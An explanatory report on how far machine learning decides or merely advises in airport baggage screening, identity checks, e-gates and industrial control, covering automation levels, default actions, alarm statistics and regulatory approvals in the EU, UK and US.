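# Does AI run airport security, aircraft and critical infrastructure, or advise the people who do?

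## What it means for an AI system to run something

Airports, airlines, air traffic services, power grids and industrial plants all use machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Typical uses are finding forbidden objects in X-ray images, matching faces to passport photographs, forecasting the next day's electricity demand and detecting unusual vibration in a pump. News reports and sales brochures often describe such software as "running" the airport or the grid. This may mean that a model produces a number a planner is free to ignore, or that its output moves a valve without anyone monitoring it.

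Much of this equipment is operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the category broadly in its 2023 security guide, including devices that monitor the physical world as well as devices that control it. Its examples include industrial control systems, transport systems and instruments that only measure their surroundings. So when an operator announces that it has put AI into its operational technology, the AI may not control anything.

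### From sensor to action

Getting from a measurement to a physical action takes four steps. A sensor takes a measurement, such as an X-ray image, a radar return or a temperature. A model turns the measurement into an output, such as a score, a label or a forecast. A person or an automated system then makes a decision based on that output, and a physical action follows. When a suitcase goes through a scanner, for example, the scanner produces an image, the model marks a dark shape and scores it as a likely knife, an officer looks at the image and decides to have the case opened, and a colleague opens it. The model performs only the second step. The same parts could also be connected so that the score alone sends the case onto another belt.

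EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses a similar breakdown in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It took the scheme from human factors research. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives and carrying out the choice. Each function can be automated to a different degree, so a system may not have a single overall level of automation. A baggage system, for example, might automate almost all of the analysis but none of the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. An officer who used to look at every image may now look only at the ones a model has flagged.

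"Surveillance" here means the early part of this chain, which is watching people, bags, aircraft and equipment. Air traffic controllers use the word for radar and the other ways they locate aircraft, and a plant engineer who tracks a turbine's vibration is doing much the same thing to a machine. An AI system can do surveillance very well and still run nothing if people carry out every step after its output.

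### Automatic systems and learned systems

Whether a system acts without a person is a separate question from whether it contains machine learning, though public discussion tends to confuse the two.

Conventional automation controls equipment by rules or equations that engineers specified in advance. A typical driverless metro has nobody in the cab and follows preset speed limits, braking curves and door rules. A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a fixed limit, in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve. An electricity demand forecast, by contrast, can come from a model trained on years of weather and consumption data, but the forecast does not itself switch anything on or off.

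Official terminology can add to the confusion between AI and conventional automation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government agencies, counts some conventional automation as AI. Its examples of AI without machine learning include ladder logic, a way of programming industrial controllers as a diagram of switches ("if the tank is full and the pump is on, stop the pump"), and a class of safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. By that definition, a factory could truthfully say it has used AI in its control room for decades even if it has never used machine learning. The document then distinguishes these systems from machine learning and language models, and focuses on the latter because they raise more complex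 safety and security problems.

According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026), airports have long used rule-based camera systems, and most airports, including many smaller ones, still rely on traditional systems.

Even a product that contains a learned model consists largely of other components. EASA describes an "AI-based system" as several traditional subsystems and at least one that contains a learned model, with ordinary code preparing the model's input and processing its output. Whether AI runs the system depends on which part determines the outcome. Suppose a learned detector scores a bag at 0.83 and a line of ordinary code stops the belt for any score above 0.7. An engineer chose the threshold, but the score determines which bags stop, so the deciding part is learned. If the same detector only sorts images into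 a queue and a written rule sends every tenth bag for a search, the learned model plays no part in the decision to search.

A learned model also doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, and excludes those that keep adjusting themselves in service. Freezing a model gives the regulator a stable system to examine, but the model can still perform worse when conditions change. CISA lists "model drift" among the risks, which occurs when a plant changes its process and the new data no longer resemble the training data.

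Where learned models sit in a plant gives some hint of what they do there. CISA goes through the layers of the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks that starts with sensors and motors at the bottom and ends with business computers at the top. Predictive models typically belong in the lower, operational layers and language models in the business layers. In the supervisory layers, CISA's examples all give advice: they warn operators of early signs of a fault, predict when equipment will need maintenance or recommend a course of action. One layer up from the sensors, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Balancing loads and keeping equipment safe could involve action with no person in between.

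That kind of action usually takes the form of closed-loop control, in which a system measures a process, changes it and measures again, with no person between the steps. A thermostat does this to hold a room at a target temperature, say 20 degrees, called the set point. A learned model can operate the heater directly, or it can choose the set point and leave a conventional controller to maintain it. In the second design, whether the model runs the system or advises the people who do depends on whether a person must confirm each new set point.

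### Who acts, and who can stop it

Three arrangements are possible once a model has produced its output. In an advisory system the output has no effect until a person acts on it. A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. An unsupervised system acts with no person watching in real time. (Machine learning has its own, unrelated use of these words: "supervised learning" means training on examples with the right answers attached, and says nothing about who watches the finished product.)

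Aviation has a roughly similar official scale. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four levels based on how the system relates to its human user.

| EASA level | What the system does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None: no decision depends on it |
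| 1, augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Advisory |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Makes automatic decisions or takes automatic actions under human oversight | Supervised |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Supervised or unsupervised, depending on whether anyone is watching |

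In the 2024 concept paper, EASA puts a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends, at Level 1. A system that decides at the last permitted height whether to continue a landing is at Level 2, because the pilot can still overrule it and go around. In the lower half of Level 3, a person monitors remotely and can override the system for safety when alerted; in the upper half, there is no user to override it. The lower half is hard to place because the person may be following the operation on a screen, which is supervision, or waiting in another room for an alarm, which is supervision only if the alarm works.

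Guidance on Level 3 is also very new. EASA (2026) released a draft for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. Describing a level does not show that any system at that level has been approved to fly.

Two features of the ladder limit what a level can reveal. It is a fixed label for the highest capability a system offers, as EASA explains, while the actual degree of automation can change between phases of a flight or after a failure. A Level 2 system may spend most of its day giving advice. And the ladder grades the authority of the user without recording what happens when the user does nothing. Three questions get closer to the facts:

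- Is the deciding part a learned model?
- What is the default action, meaning what happens to the bag, passenger, aircraft or valve if no person responds to the model's output?
- Who can stop it in the time available?

The default action deserves the most attention because descriptions of a system often omit it. Two baggage lines might have the same scanner, model and officer, but on the first a flagged bag continues towards the aircraft unless the officer stops it, while on the second it waits until the officer releases it. If the officer is distracted, the first line can let a threat through, whereas the second delays the bag. On the second line, the model holds the bag before a person decides whether to open it, so "a human makes the final decision" is true but incomplete. If nobody checks the bags that the model doesn't flag, its decision to clear them is final.

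A person can intervene effectively only if they have time to notice the output, understand it, choose what to do and do it before the consequence becomes irreversible. They have hours to act on a forecast of tomorrow's demand, seconds with an automatic gate, and no time with a relay, which is why engineers settle the relay's behaviour beforehand. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible under advanced automation.

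Even supervisors who have time to check a machine's output may accept it without checking it sufficiently. This tendency, called automation bias, can make their supervision nominal. CISA adds that operators who rely on a model may miss whatever it misses, and may gradually lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, which would leave them less able to take over even when they have the authority to do so.

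### What an alarm is worth

Many of these systems end in an alarm, and three figures describe how good the alarm is. The detection rate is the share of real threats or faults that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and it is the figure that matters to the person who has to respond. The first two describe the detector at a given setting; the last also depends on how common threats are. If *p* is the share of cases that are real threats, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

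$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The top of the fraction counts true alarms and the bottom counts all alarms.

Even when a system detects most threats and rarely flags harmless cases, nearly all its alarms can be false, which most people would not expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one case in 10,000 is a real threat, and that the system detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it will flag on average 0.9 real threats and about 100 harmless cases, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

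Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%, because false alarms would still far outnumber true ones. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would raise that share to 47%. An engineer can usually lower the false alarm rate without a new model by raising the score at which the system flags a case, but the system then misses more real threats.

The detector is still useful. The chance of a threat was one in 10,000 before the scan, and it is about ninety times higher after an alarm. That justifies looking again, but it is a poor reason to arrest someone or shut down a plant. The effect of false alarms therefore depends on what the system does by default. If every alarm stops something automatically, about a hundred harmless cases stop for each real one. If an alarm only turns on a warning light, the person watching will learn that nearly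 all the alarms are false. CISA warns that false alarms in industrial plants can cause needless downtime and distract operators into making errors.

The same arithmetic explains why headline figures can mislead. "Accuracy", the share of all cases that a system gets right, is about 99.0% for the detector in the example. A machine that never flags anything would score 99.99%, since it would be wrong only about the one threat. Test results can also mislead. If an evaluator plants a threat in half of the test bags, 99% of this detector's alarms will be right, but that share will fall sharply with ordinary luggage. Faults in machinery may be much more common than bombs in suitcases. If one in every hundred readings came from a real fault, nearly half of the same detector's alarms would be genuine, so a good record in maintenance is no guide to performance in security.

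### What outsiders can find out

Public evidence comes from regulators' guidance and approvals, government inventories of AI use, procurement records, audits, accident investigations, published trials, and announcements by operators and vendors, though inventories and marketing need to be checked. Guidance explains how a system should work but gives little evidence of whether anyone has installed it. CISA, for example, presents its examples as a mixture of established and potential uses. Much of the other evidence is secret. Security agencies tend to withhold detection rates and alarm settings because smugglers could use them to avoid detection, and grid and plant operators have similar reasons to withhold control settings. An outsider who lacks any one of the formula's three inputs cannot calculate how much to trust an alarm. For rare threats, the agency may not know either, because a weapon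 that passes unnoticed leaves no record.

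## X-ray and CT screening of bags

Airports screen hold bags mainly for bombs, because passengers can't reach these bags during the flight. Cabin bags stay with their owners, so officers also have to find guns, knives and anything else a passenger could use as a weapon. This difference matters for the software because explosives are recognizable mostly by their material, which a scanner can estimate from physics, and knives mostly by their shape.

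### From X-ray beam to alarm

A scanner sends X-rays through a bag and measures how much of the beam comes out on the far side. Every material weakens the beam at its own rate, and the losses add up along the way. If $I_0$ is the intensity going in and $I$ the intensity coming out, then

$$\ln\frac{I_0}{I} = \int \mu\,ds$$

Here $\mu$, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material at each point absorbs or scatters X-rays, and the integral adds it up along the beam's path. One measurement gives only this total, so a thin piece of steel and a thick stack of paper can weaken the beam equally and look equally bright.

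Scanners address this by measuring at two X-ray energies. At low energies, the loss depends heavily on the atomic numbers of the material's elements. At higher energies, it depends mostly on how many electrons the beam meets, which roughly follows density. Comparing the two readings gives an "effective atomic number", a single figure for a mixture of elements. This figure separates metals from organic materials well, but many explosives are organic, as are food, soap and paper.

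Computed tomography (CT) adds depth by measuring the bag from many angles and reconstructing the object from those flat views. In the classic method, filtered back-projection, software sharpens each view with a mathematical filter, spreads it back across the image along the lines the X-rays took, and adds all the views together. This produces a three-dimensional grid of small cells, each with its own attenuation value, so the software can estimate an object's density without interference from whatever lies in front of it. European rules have pushed airports towards CT because each new standard requires machines to detect smaller quantities of explosive. Peral Pecharromán, whose team was testing the machines, said in Future Airport's *The magic number* that most candidates for Standard 3 used CT, whereas Standard 2 machines had mainly taken X-ray pictures from several angles.

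All of this is physics and geometry, and engineers can write every step as an equation. A neural network can help clean up a noisy image, but the method doesn't depend on one. The next two steps usually use machine learning.

The first step is segmentation, in which software groups neighbouring cells with similar values into objects. It may merge a bottle with the book it lies against, or split a crumpled packet into three objects. Such errors carry into each object's volume and mass, which the software calculates from the grouping. The second step is classification. A simple classifier raises an alarm for any object whose density and effective atomic number fall within a range typical of explosives and whose mass exceeds a minimum. If engineers write those ranges by hand, this is conventional automation. A learned classifier instead learns the boundary from scans of known threats and harmless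 bags. A deep neural network (a learned model with many layers) can do both steps at once, directly from the image.

Ortyl writes in *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* that many earlier systems matched images against predefined signatures or features, while modern ones use deep learning. He is a chief engineer at Leidos, which makes scanners, and he gives no performance figures, but his account fits the difference between the two tasks. The steel in a pistol is much like the steel in a drill, so density ranges are little help in finding a pistol, and it is hard to write a rule that covers the shape of every knife at every angle.

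The EU's requirements for explosives suit the physics-based approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires explosive detection equipment to raise an alarm for specified quantities of explosive, whatever the material's shape, position or orientation. The equipment must also raise an alarm for any item that prevents it from detecting explosives, so an object too dense for the X-rays to penetrate must trigger one.

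### Hold bags: the machine clears most of them

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for screening passengers and luggage at US airports, gives the clearest official account of who decides. TSA (2022) says that in a new system with two CT machines at Long Beach Airport in California, the machine determines whether a bag is clear to travel. If the software finds a possible threat, it sends the image to an officer in another location, who either clears the bag on screen or sends it for a physical search. A bag that the machine clears goes onto the aircraft "without any TSA contact". TSA (2023) used the same words about a new system at Saipan, in the Northern Mariana Islands.

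In TSA's description, officers receive an image only after an alarm, so nobody looks at the other bags, even if "contact" refers only to touching them. TSA says that the "vast majority" of bags need no further screening. Those bags fly by default, and the machine makes the decision by itself, so the system is unsupervised in the sense defined earlier.

In April 2022, TSA was screening about 1.4 million checked bags a day and physically inspecting about 5% of them, or some 70,000. The machines and the officers at the screens cleared the rest, though TSA doesn't say how many each cleared. Since bombs in luggage are extremely rare, practically all of those 70,000 searches must have followed false alarms. Officers at the screens reduce the number of searches by releasing flagged bags that look harmless. At Long Beach, each CT machine can process 600 bags an hour, or one every six seconds, and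 the whole system has six search tables.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether the software that clears these bags is AI. TSA says only that its developers programmed the software to detect potential threats. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment, publishes the algorithm versions that have passed. The hold-baggage list from ECAC (2026) includes a Leidos scanner that reached Standard 3 in May 2011 with detection algorithm 06.17. Deep learning became prominent in image recognition more than a year later, so the algorithm is very unlikely to be a deep network, although its designers may well have fitted its thresholds to test scans. Automatic clearance of hold bags is therefore older than the current wave of AI. Replacing a hand-written classifier with a learned one changes how the machine decides, but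 people had already stopped viewing every bag.

The public evidence for Europe is less direct. EU rules let an airport screen hold baggage with explosive detection equipment alone. This is compatible with the American arrangement, but the rules do not describe it explicitly, and the detailed requirements are in a Commission decision that is not public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), the February amendment to the aviation security rules, did not change the chapters on hold and cabin baggage.

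In its roadmap for checked baggage, TSA plans for regional review of alarm images, which may place the reviewing officer further from the scanner. It also plans for detection algorithms from companies other than the scanner's maker.

### Cabin bags: the officer looks for what the machine can't name

People usually have much more to do at the checkpoint. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA is looking at using AI to improve security screening processes* (2024) reports that the scanner identifies explosives and officers look for everything else on the prohibited list. An officer therefore has to look at every image, including the great majority that show nothing prohibited.

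Automated prohibited item detection (APID or APIDS in European documents) takes over some of the work of searching bags. The software analyses the CT image and marks objects such as firearms, blades and ammunition. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the British scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection, describes two ways to use it. In the first, the software frames suspect items for an officer who is already looking at the image, which makes it an advisory system. In the second, called alarm-only viewing, officers see an image only when the software has flagged something.

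The algorithm can be the same whether officers view every image or only those that trigger an alarm. The difference is in the concept of operations, the document that sets out how staff use the equipment, and this changes the default action. When officers view every image, one of them still checks a bag that the software fails to flag before it can reach the aircraft. Under alarm-only viewing, that bag goes back to its owner without an officer seeing its image.

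Since 1 April 2023, EU law has allowed screeners to view only the images that trigger an alarm. The Commission's 2023 regulation requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. For explosive detection equipment, which at the checkpoint now usually means CT, either a screener must view each image or prohibited item software must analyse it. The software option is the legal basis for alarm-only viewing, and the regulation accepts the software only in combination with explosive detection equipment.

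Under the same regulation, if the explosive detection equipment raises an alarm, staff must screen the bag again by another method, although there is an exception for older machines without the new software. But if the prohibited item software raises an alarm, staff must resolve it "to the satisfaction of the screener". An officer who recognises the marked object as a harmless tool could presumably let the bag go.

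### What happens to detection when people see only flagged bags

Whether adding an officer to a machine makes screening safer depends on how the airport combines the two. Suppose the machine detects 90% of prohibited items, an officer detects 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning the officer is as likely to detect an item the machine misses as any other. These figures are invented because agencies keep the real ones secret.

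If either of them can send a bag for a search, an item gets through only when both miss it:

$$1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.8) = 0.98$$

If the officer sees only the bags that the machine has flagged, and can clear them on screen, both have to catch the item:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

So the same machine and officer miss 2% of prohibited items in one arrangement and 28% in the other. The second result is worse than the machine or the officer would achieve alone. The table adds the workload for 10,000 harmless bags, assuming the machine wrongly flags 10% of them and the officer 5%.

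| Arrangement | Prohibited items stopped | Harmless bags whose image an officer views | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer views every image, no machine | 80% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Officer views every image, and either can send the bag for a search | 98% | 10,000 | 1,450 |
| Officer views only flagged images and can clear them | 72% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Every machine alarm leads straight to a search | 90% | 0 | 1,000 |

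Airports want alarm-only viewing because it cuts the number of images to view by nine tenths and nearly eliminates needless searches, as the workload columns show. In this example, it also leads to more missed items.

The 98% comes with a condition that is easy to overlook: every machine alarm must lead to a search, whatever the officer thinks of it. At a checkpoint where officers view every image but may also dismiss the machine's marks, the result depends on how well they do with and without a mark. If $a$ is the officer's detection rate for items the machine has marked and $b$ the rate for items it has missed, the combined rate is

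$$0.9\,a + 0.1\,b$$

If the marks make no difference and both rates stay at 0.8, the total is 0.8, and the software has not improved detection. If a mark raises $a$ to 0.95 and $b$ stays at 0.8, the total is about 0.94. If officers also come to rely on the marks, so that $b$ falls to 0.5, the total is about 0.91.

In alarm-only viewing, $b$ is zero, so the combined detection rate can't exceed the machine's own, here 90%, however good the officers are. Its defenders reasonably reply that an officer looking at one marked object in a tenth of the images may do much better than one searching every bag for hours. If $a$ were 0.95, the combined rate would be about 86%, compared with 80% for the unaided officer. To break even, $a$ has to reach about 0.89. Experiments are needed to show whether real screeners improve that much.

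Assuming that the officer and the machine miss items independently is also generous, because an item hidden in a cluttered bag is likely to be hard for both to detect. The share of items that at least one of them catches and the share that both catch always add up to 170% (90% plus 80%), so more overlap in their misses lowers the first share and raises the second by the same amount. If the officer catches nothing that the machine misses, the first share falls from 98% to 90% and the second rises from 72% to 80%. This narrows the gap between the arrangements, but even in this extreme case alarm-only viewing only equals the unaided officer, unless the machine's marks help the officer spot items.

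The same arithmetic applies to automatic clearance of hold bags. An officer who clears a flagged suitcase on screen can lower the detection rate but can't raise it above the machine's. It therefore makes sense that the EU's cabin rules require a second screening method after an explosives alarm, so that an officer can't overrule the machine after one glance at an image.

The security of the software also matters more once officers stop seeing images of bags that raise no alarm. An officer who views every image might notice that a scanner had stopped marking obvious weapons, but one who sees only alarms would just see fewer of them. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) describes a risk assessment of detection equipment at airports, ports and borders, which found major vulnerabilities linked to remote maintenance and listed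 malware in the equipment among the top risks.

### Approvals and use in Europe, the UK and the US

European approval of prohibited item software is recent and limited. The Commission's regulation provides for three standards, with the details again in the non-public decision. According to Smiths Detection, each standard requires a higher level of detection than the one before. ECAC's (2026) list for 28 July 2026 names two software developers, the specialist company SeeTrue (January) and Smiths Detection (April), both at Standard 1, the lowest. That list is two pages long, while ECAC's (2026) list of explosive detection systems for cabin baggage is 32 pages long.

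An entry covers only the configurations it lists, and it specifies the scanner models, detection algorithm versions, concept of operations and even the part numbers of the plastic trays. An airport that installs a newer algorithm can't assume that the old approval covers it. European aviation regulators apply the same frozen-model principle to software on aircraft. The entries show that a product passed, but they don't give its detection or false alarm rates, the pass mark or the margin by which it passed.

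Both developers present the listing as approval for alarm-only viewing. SeeTrue calls the method "Image on Alarm Only" and says that its alerts appear in the scanner's usual display for an operator to review. Smiths Detection (2026) promises "true alarm-only viewing". Bielby (2026) repeated the point in the trade press article *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reporting approval for "alarm-only screening workflows". These accounts come from companies selling the products, or from reports based on those companies' claims, but they agree with what the regulation permits.

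National authorities had acted first. The Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, NCTV, found that the Smiths software met Standard 1 and some additional Dutch requirements, Passenger Terminal Today reported. In its October 2024 announcement, *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier to Receive* (ASDNews, 2024), Smiths Detection called that certification a major step towards alarm-only viewing, which suggests that the company did not regard it as the final step. About a year later, the German Federal Police's technology centre also tested the software against Standard 1 plus national requirements, according to Dharma (2025) in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*.

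Certification permits use but doesn't prove it, and the best evidence of use comes from Frankfurt. Fraport, the airport's operator, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that it and the German Federal Police had begun regular operation of software that detects prohibited items, which it called a first in Europe. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) reported in January that the deployment covered all terminals and that staff on site still made the final decisions. This could mean that officers view every image with suspect items marked, or that they decide only about bags the software has flagged. The reports are therefore good evidence that the airport uses the software in daily operation, but weak evidence that it has adopted alarm-only viewing.

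Public evidence of AI bag screening in the UK is limited to trials. Travel News' *Schiphol tests AI screening* (2023) mentions that Glasgow and Aberdeen airports had tried Project Dartmouth, a system from the security company Pangiam and Google Cloud, before Amsterdam's Schiphol began a small-scale test. It is now harder to find out what the UK has approved since then, because *The Aviation Security (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) removed the chapter on security equipment from the public regulation that the UK inherited from the EU.

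TSA tried Project Dartmouth too. In a report to Congress on the 2023 fiscal year, TSA (2025) describes a demonstration of the system, which was meant to highlight areas of interest in CT images and identify prohibited items. The agency gained technical requirements for future purchases and shared its lessons with the vendor, but did not report buying the system. This is typical, as only 8 of the 55 demonstrations that TSA's innovation team had completed since 2016 had led to an acquisition or procurement. In 2024 the agency's head, David Pekoske, told a House hearing that TSA was developing prohibited item detection with an outside vendor as "a machine assist" for officers.

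### TSA's claim that AI supports and does not replace

TSA's most recent public account is *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper dated 20 May 2026 that the agency prepared for a meeting of civil aviation directors from North America, Central America and the Caribbean. It describes a detection algorithm that uses deep learning to find prohibited items in carry-on bags. Work with scanner makers and outside developers should extend what the algorithm detects and reduce false alarms, "allowing officers to focus on alarmed bags". The paper covers current and planned uses together, and TSA doesn't say in it how many checkpoints, if any, have the algorithm, or whether officers there still view images of bags that don't trigger an alarm. It gives no detection or false alarm rates.

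A deep network needs many labelled examples, and TSA has few images of real threats, so the agency is piloting a system that generates artificial images of bags containing test objects. The program can also label each image automatically, because it put the object there. In "physics-based" images, software simulates how X-rays would pass through the bag and what the scanner would record. Developers can then produce rare or dangerous cases at will and repeat them exactly, which would be slow and hazardous with real explosives. The US Transportation Security Laboratory is helping to check that the algorithms respond to the threats and not to irrelevant details of the image.

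That check matters because TSA intends to use synthetic images for testing as well as training. If the same simulator supplies both, an algorithm could learn the simulator's quirks and score well on the test but do worse on real luggage. TSA presents synthetic images as an addition to certification tests, so those tests presumably still include real objects and scanners. The paper says that synthetic data improve accuracy and reduce false alarms, but gives no measurements to support this.

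TSA writes that staff use AI tools to "support—not replace—their expertise", and that it keeps human oversight for "complex or ambiguous situations". The first claim holds if officers also view the images of cabin bags that the software doesn't flag, since those bags then get the same human attention they would have had without the software. If officers view only flagged bags, nobody applies any expertise to the rest, and software has replaced a person at that step. Oversight of "complex" cases doesn't help then, because the software sorts the complex cases from the simple ones, and a bag with a knife it missed would be sorted as simple.

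The claim that AI advises people is accurate for flagged bags in either arrangement, because an officer still decides what the object is and what to do about it. But TSA's descriptions of Long Beach and Saipan show that the machine now makes the decision on most hold bags, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Sellers are blunter than the agency about replacing jobs. At an industry exhibition, a SeeTrue representative told Passenger Terminal Today that software that detects prohibited items would give airports higher throughput "with less headcount", and in future "a lot fewer officers" on the floor.

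## Face recognition, automated gates and body scanners

Passengers go through three kinds of check while their bags are scanned. An officer or a machine confirms who they are, a government system checks whether they may fly or enter the country, and a scanner detects objects under their clothes. Face recognition now handles much of the identity checks, and it always relies on a learned model. The other two kinds of check are older and often work without one.

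### How software compares two faces

The software finds the face in a camera image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and nose fall in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. They don't program it to measure particular features, such as the width of a nose, and the individual numbers usually don't correspond to anything a person could name.

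Comparing two templates takes only arithmetic. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists, a common similarity score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and lower otherwise. The operator picks a threshold $t$, and the software reports a match if $s \ge t$.

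In a one-to-one comparison, the passenger presents a passport or driving licence and the software compares their live face with the photograph on it. A false match means the software accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match means it fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. If the threat is an impostor with somebody else's passport, the detection rate is one minus the false match rate, and the false alarm rate is the false non-match rate.

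Take invented but plausible figures: one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, the false match rate is 0.1% and the false non-match rate is 2%. Out of 10,000 travellers, the system rejects about 200 honest people and, almost certainly, the one impostor. As with other alarms about rare threats, nearly all the rejections are therefore mistakes. (A later section covers experiments on how well people check a face match.)

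The other error, accepting an impostor, would happen once per 10 million travellers at the false match rate measured on random pairs of strangers. That rate understates the risk, because an impostor can choose a passport whose owner looks like him. If the rate for such lookalikes were 5%, one impostor would get through per 200,000 travellers. Many algorithms also had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others in tests that NIST published in 2019.

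A one-to-many search needs no document. The software compares the live face with every template in a gallery and returns the best match above the threshold. Each extra template is another chance of error. If $f$ is the false match rate for a single comparison and $N$ the size of the gallery, a person who is not in the gallery will match somebody with a probability of about

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

if the comparisons are independent. With $f$ at one in 100,000, the probability is 0.5% for a gallery of 500 people and 9.5% for a gallery of 10,000. To get the larger gallery back down to 0.5%, the operator would need a false match rate per comparison about twenty times lower, and a threshold that strict would reject more honest travellers. Airports can instead keep the gallery small by including only people who are due to travel. Police who search a crowd for wanted faces can't limit the crowd in this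 way, and the next section deals with their systems.

### The officer's podium at a US checkpoint

At most large US airports, TSA does one-to-one face comparison with a unit called CAT-2, which stands at the podium where an officer checks identity documents. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that the unit was at nearly 250 airports. The unit reads the passenger's document, looks up their flight and screening status, photographs them and compares the photo with the one on the document. The officer sees the result on a screen and directs the passenger onwards.

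When the unit reports a mismatch, the officer decides what happens next. They can compare the face with the document by eye, ask for another document or call a supervisor. The podium is an advisory system in the terms used earlier, because the score does not open or close any barrier. By default, every passenger waits until the officer waves them on or resolves the mismatch. A match still influences the officer, because someone with a long queue has little reason to repeat a comparison that the unit has just made.

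TSA describes the technology as a way to automate the existing manual check. It says it uses CAT-2 only to verify identity at the podium and determine access to physical screening, and it rules out surveillance and law enforcement uses. Travellers who decline the photograph get an ordinary document check from the officer, with "no issue and no delay", according to the agency.

The most detailed outside account of these programmes is a May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency that reviews how counterterrorism measures affect privacy and civil liberties. It traces TSA's use of face recognition from the first experiments in 2017. The board could not vote on the report because President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Past and present staff wrote the report and Williams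 released it herself, according to Biometric Update, which also said it was unclear whether the leaders of TSA or its parent department had accepted the findings. The staff's description of the checkpoint is no less useful without a vote, but the recommendations carry less weight because the board never formally adopted them. TSA would not have had to follow them even if the board had adopted them.

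TSA's assurance about opting out is harder to test than the matching, because it depends on what officers say to passengers at the checkpoint. The camera takes a passenger's picture unless they speak up. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, collected feedback from hundreds of travellers at 91 airports. According to Biometric Update, the group asked TSA to halt face recognition until the public had debated it, and to set up a dedicated complaints procedure by December 2025. The travellers who responded were not a random sample, so their feedback can't show how often officers discourage refusals, but it is evidence that declining sometimes causes trouble.

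### Border gates that open by themselves

An electronic passport gate, or e-gate, makes much the same comparison as the podium but uses the result to control a barrier. The traveller puts a passport on a reader, the gate reads the photograph stored in the passport's chip, and a camera photographs the traveller's face. The system also checks the passport against official records and watchlists. If the face matches and the checks find no problem, the barrier opens. Race and Austin (2024) of the BBC reported that e-gates let people enter the UK without talking to a Border Force officer.

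A traveller whom the gate accepts can therefore enter without anyone's approval. A traveller whom it rejects waits behind the barrier until an officer at a desk examines the passport. Tech Monitor notes that Border Force supervises all UK gates. The Schengen Borders Code, which governs the external borders of most EU countries, likewise requires border guards to supervise automated systems and watch for misuse. But an officer who oversees a row of gates can't compare every traveller's face with their passport. This supervision is better suited to catching two people who squeeze through together, or a traveller behaving oddly, than a false match, which looks just like a correct one.

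A failure on 7 May 2024 shows how much the UK border depends on these gates. Engineers detected a network fault at 7.44pm, and *Passport e-gates fail at Heathrow, Gatwick and Manchester airports* (Clatworthy, 2024) quotes a Home Office statement that a contingency plan began within six minutes. TTG, a travel trade publication, reported that the fault affected the more than 270 gates at the UK's major airports and rail terminals and that officers had to process all arrivals by hand. The gates came back shortly after midnight.

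The Immigration Services Union, which represents border staff, estimated that 60% to 80% of passengers use the gates, depending on the airport, according to Travel Tomorrow. If so, the desks normally handle 20% to 40% of passengers, and when the gates stop, they have to handle two and a half to five times their usual load. Staff can open more desks, but late on a Tuesday evening an airport is unlikely to have several times its usual number of officers available.

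The Home Office insisted that the failure had never compromised border security, which is believable because a gate without power or data stays shut. A fault therefore causes queues but doesn't let unchecked people in. There is no sign that face matching was at fault. The Home Office blamed the network, without which the matching was useless. Staff can still check passports without the gates, but only slowly. They had to do so until about 8pm on 25 April, less than two weeks before this failure, because of another fault. TTG also recalled a longer outage over a bank holiday weekend in May 2023.

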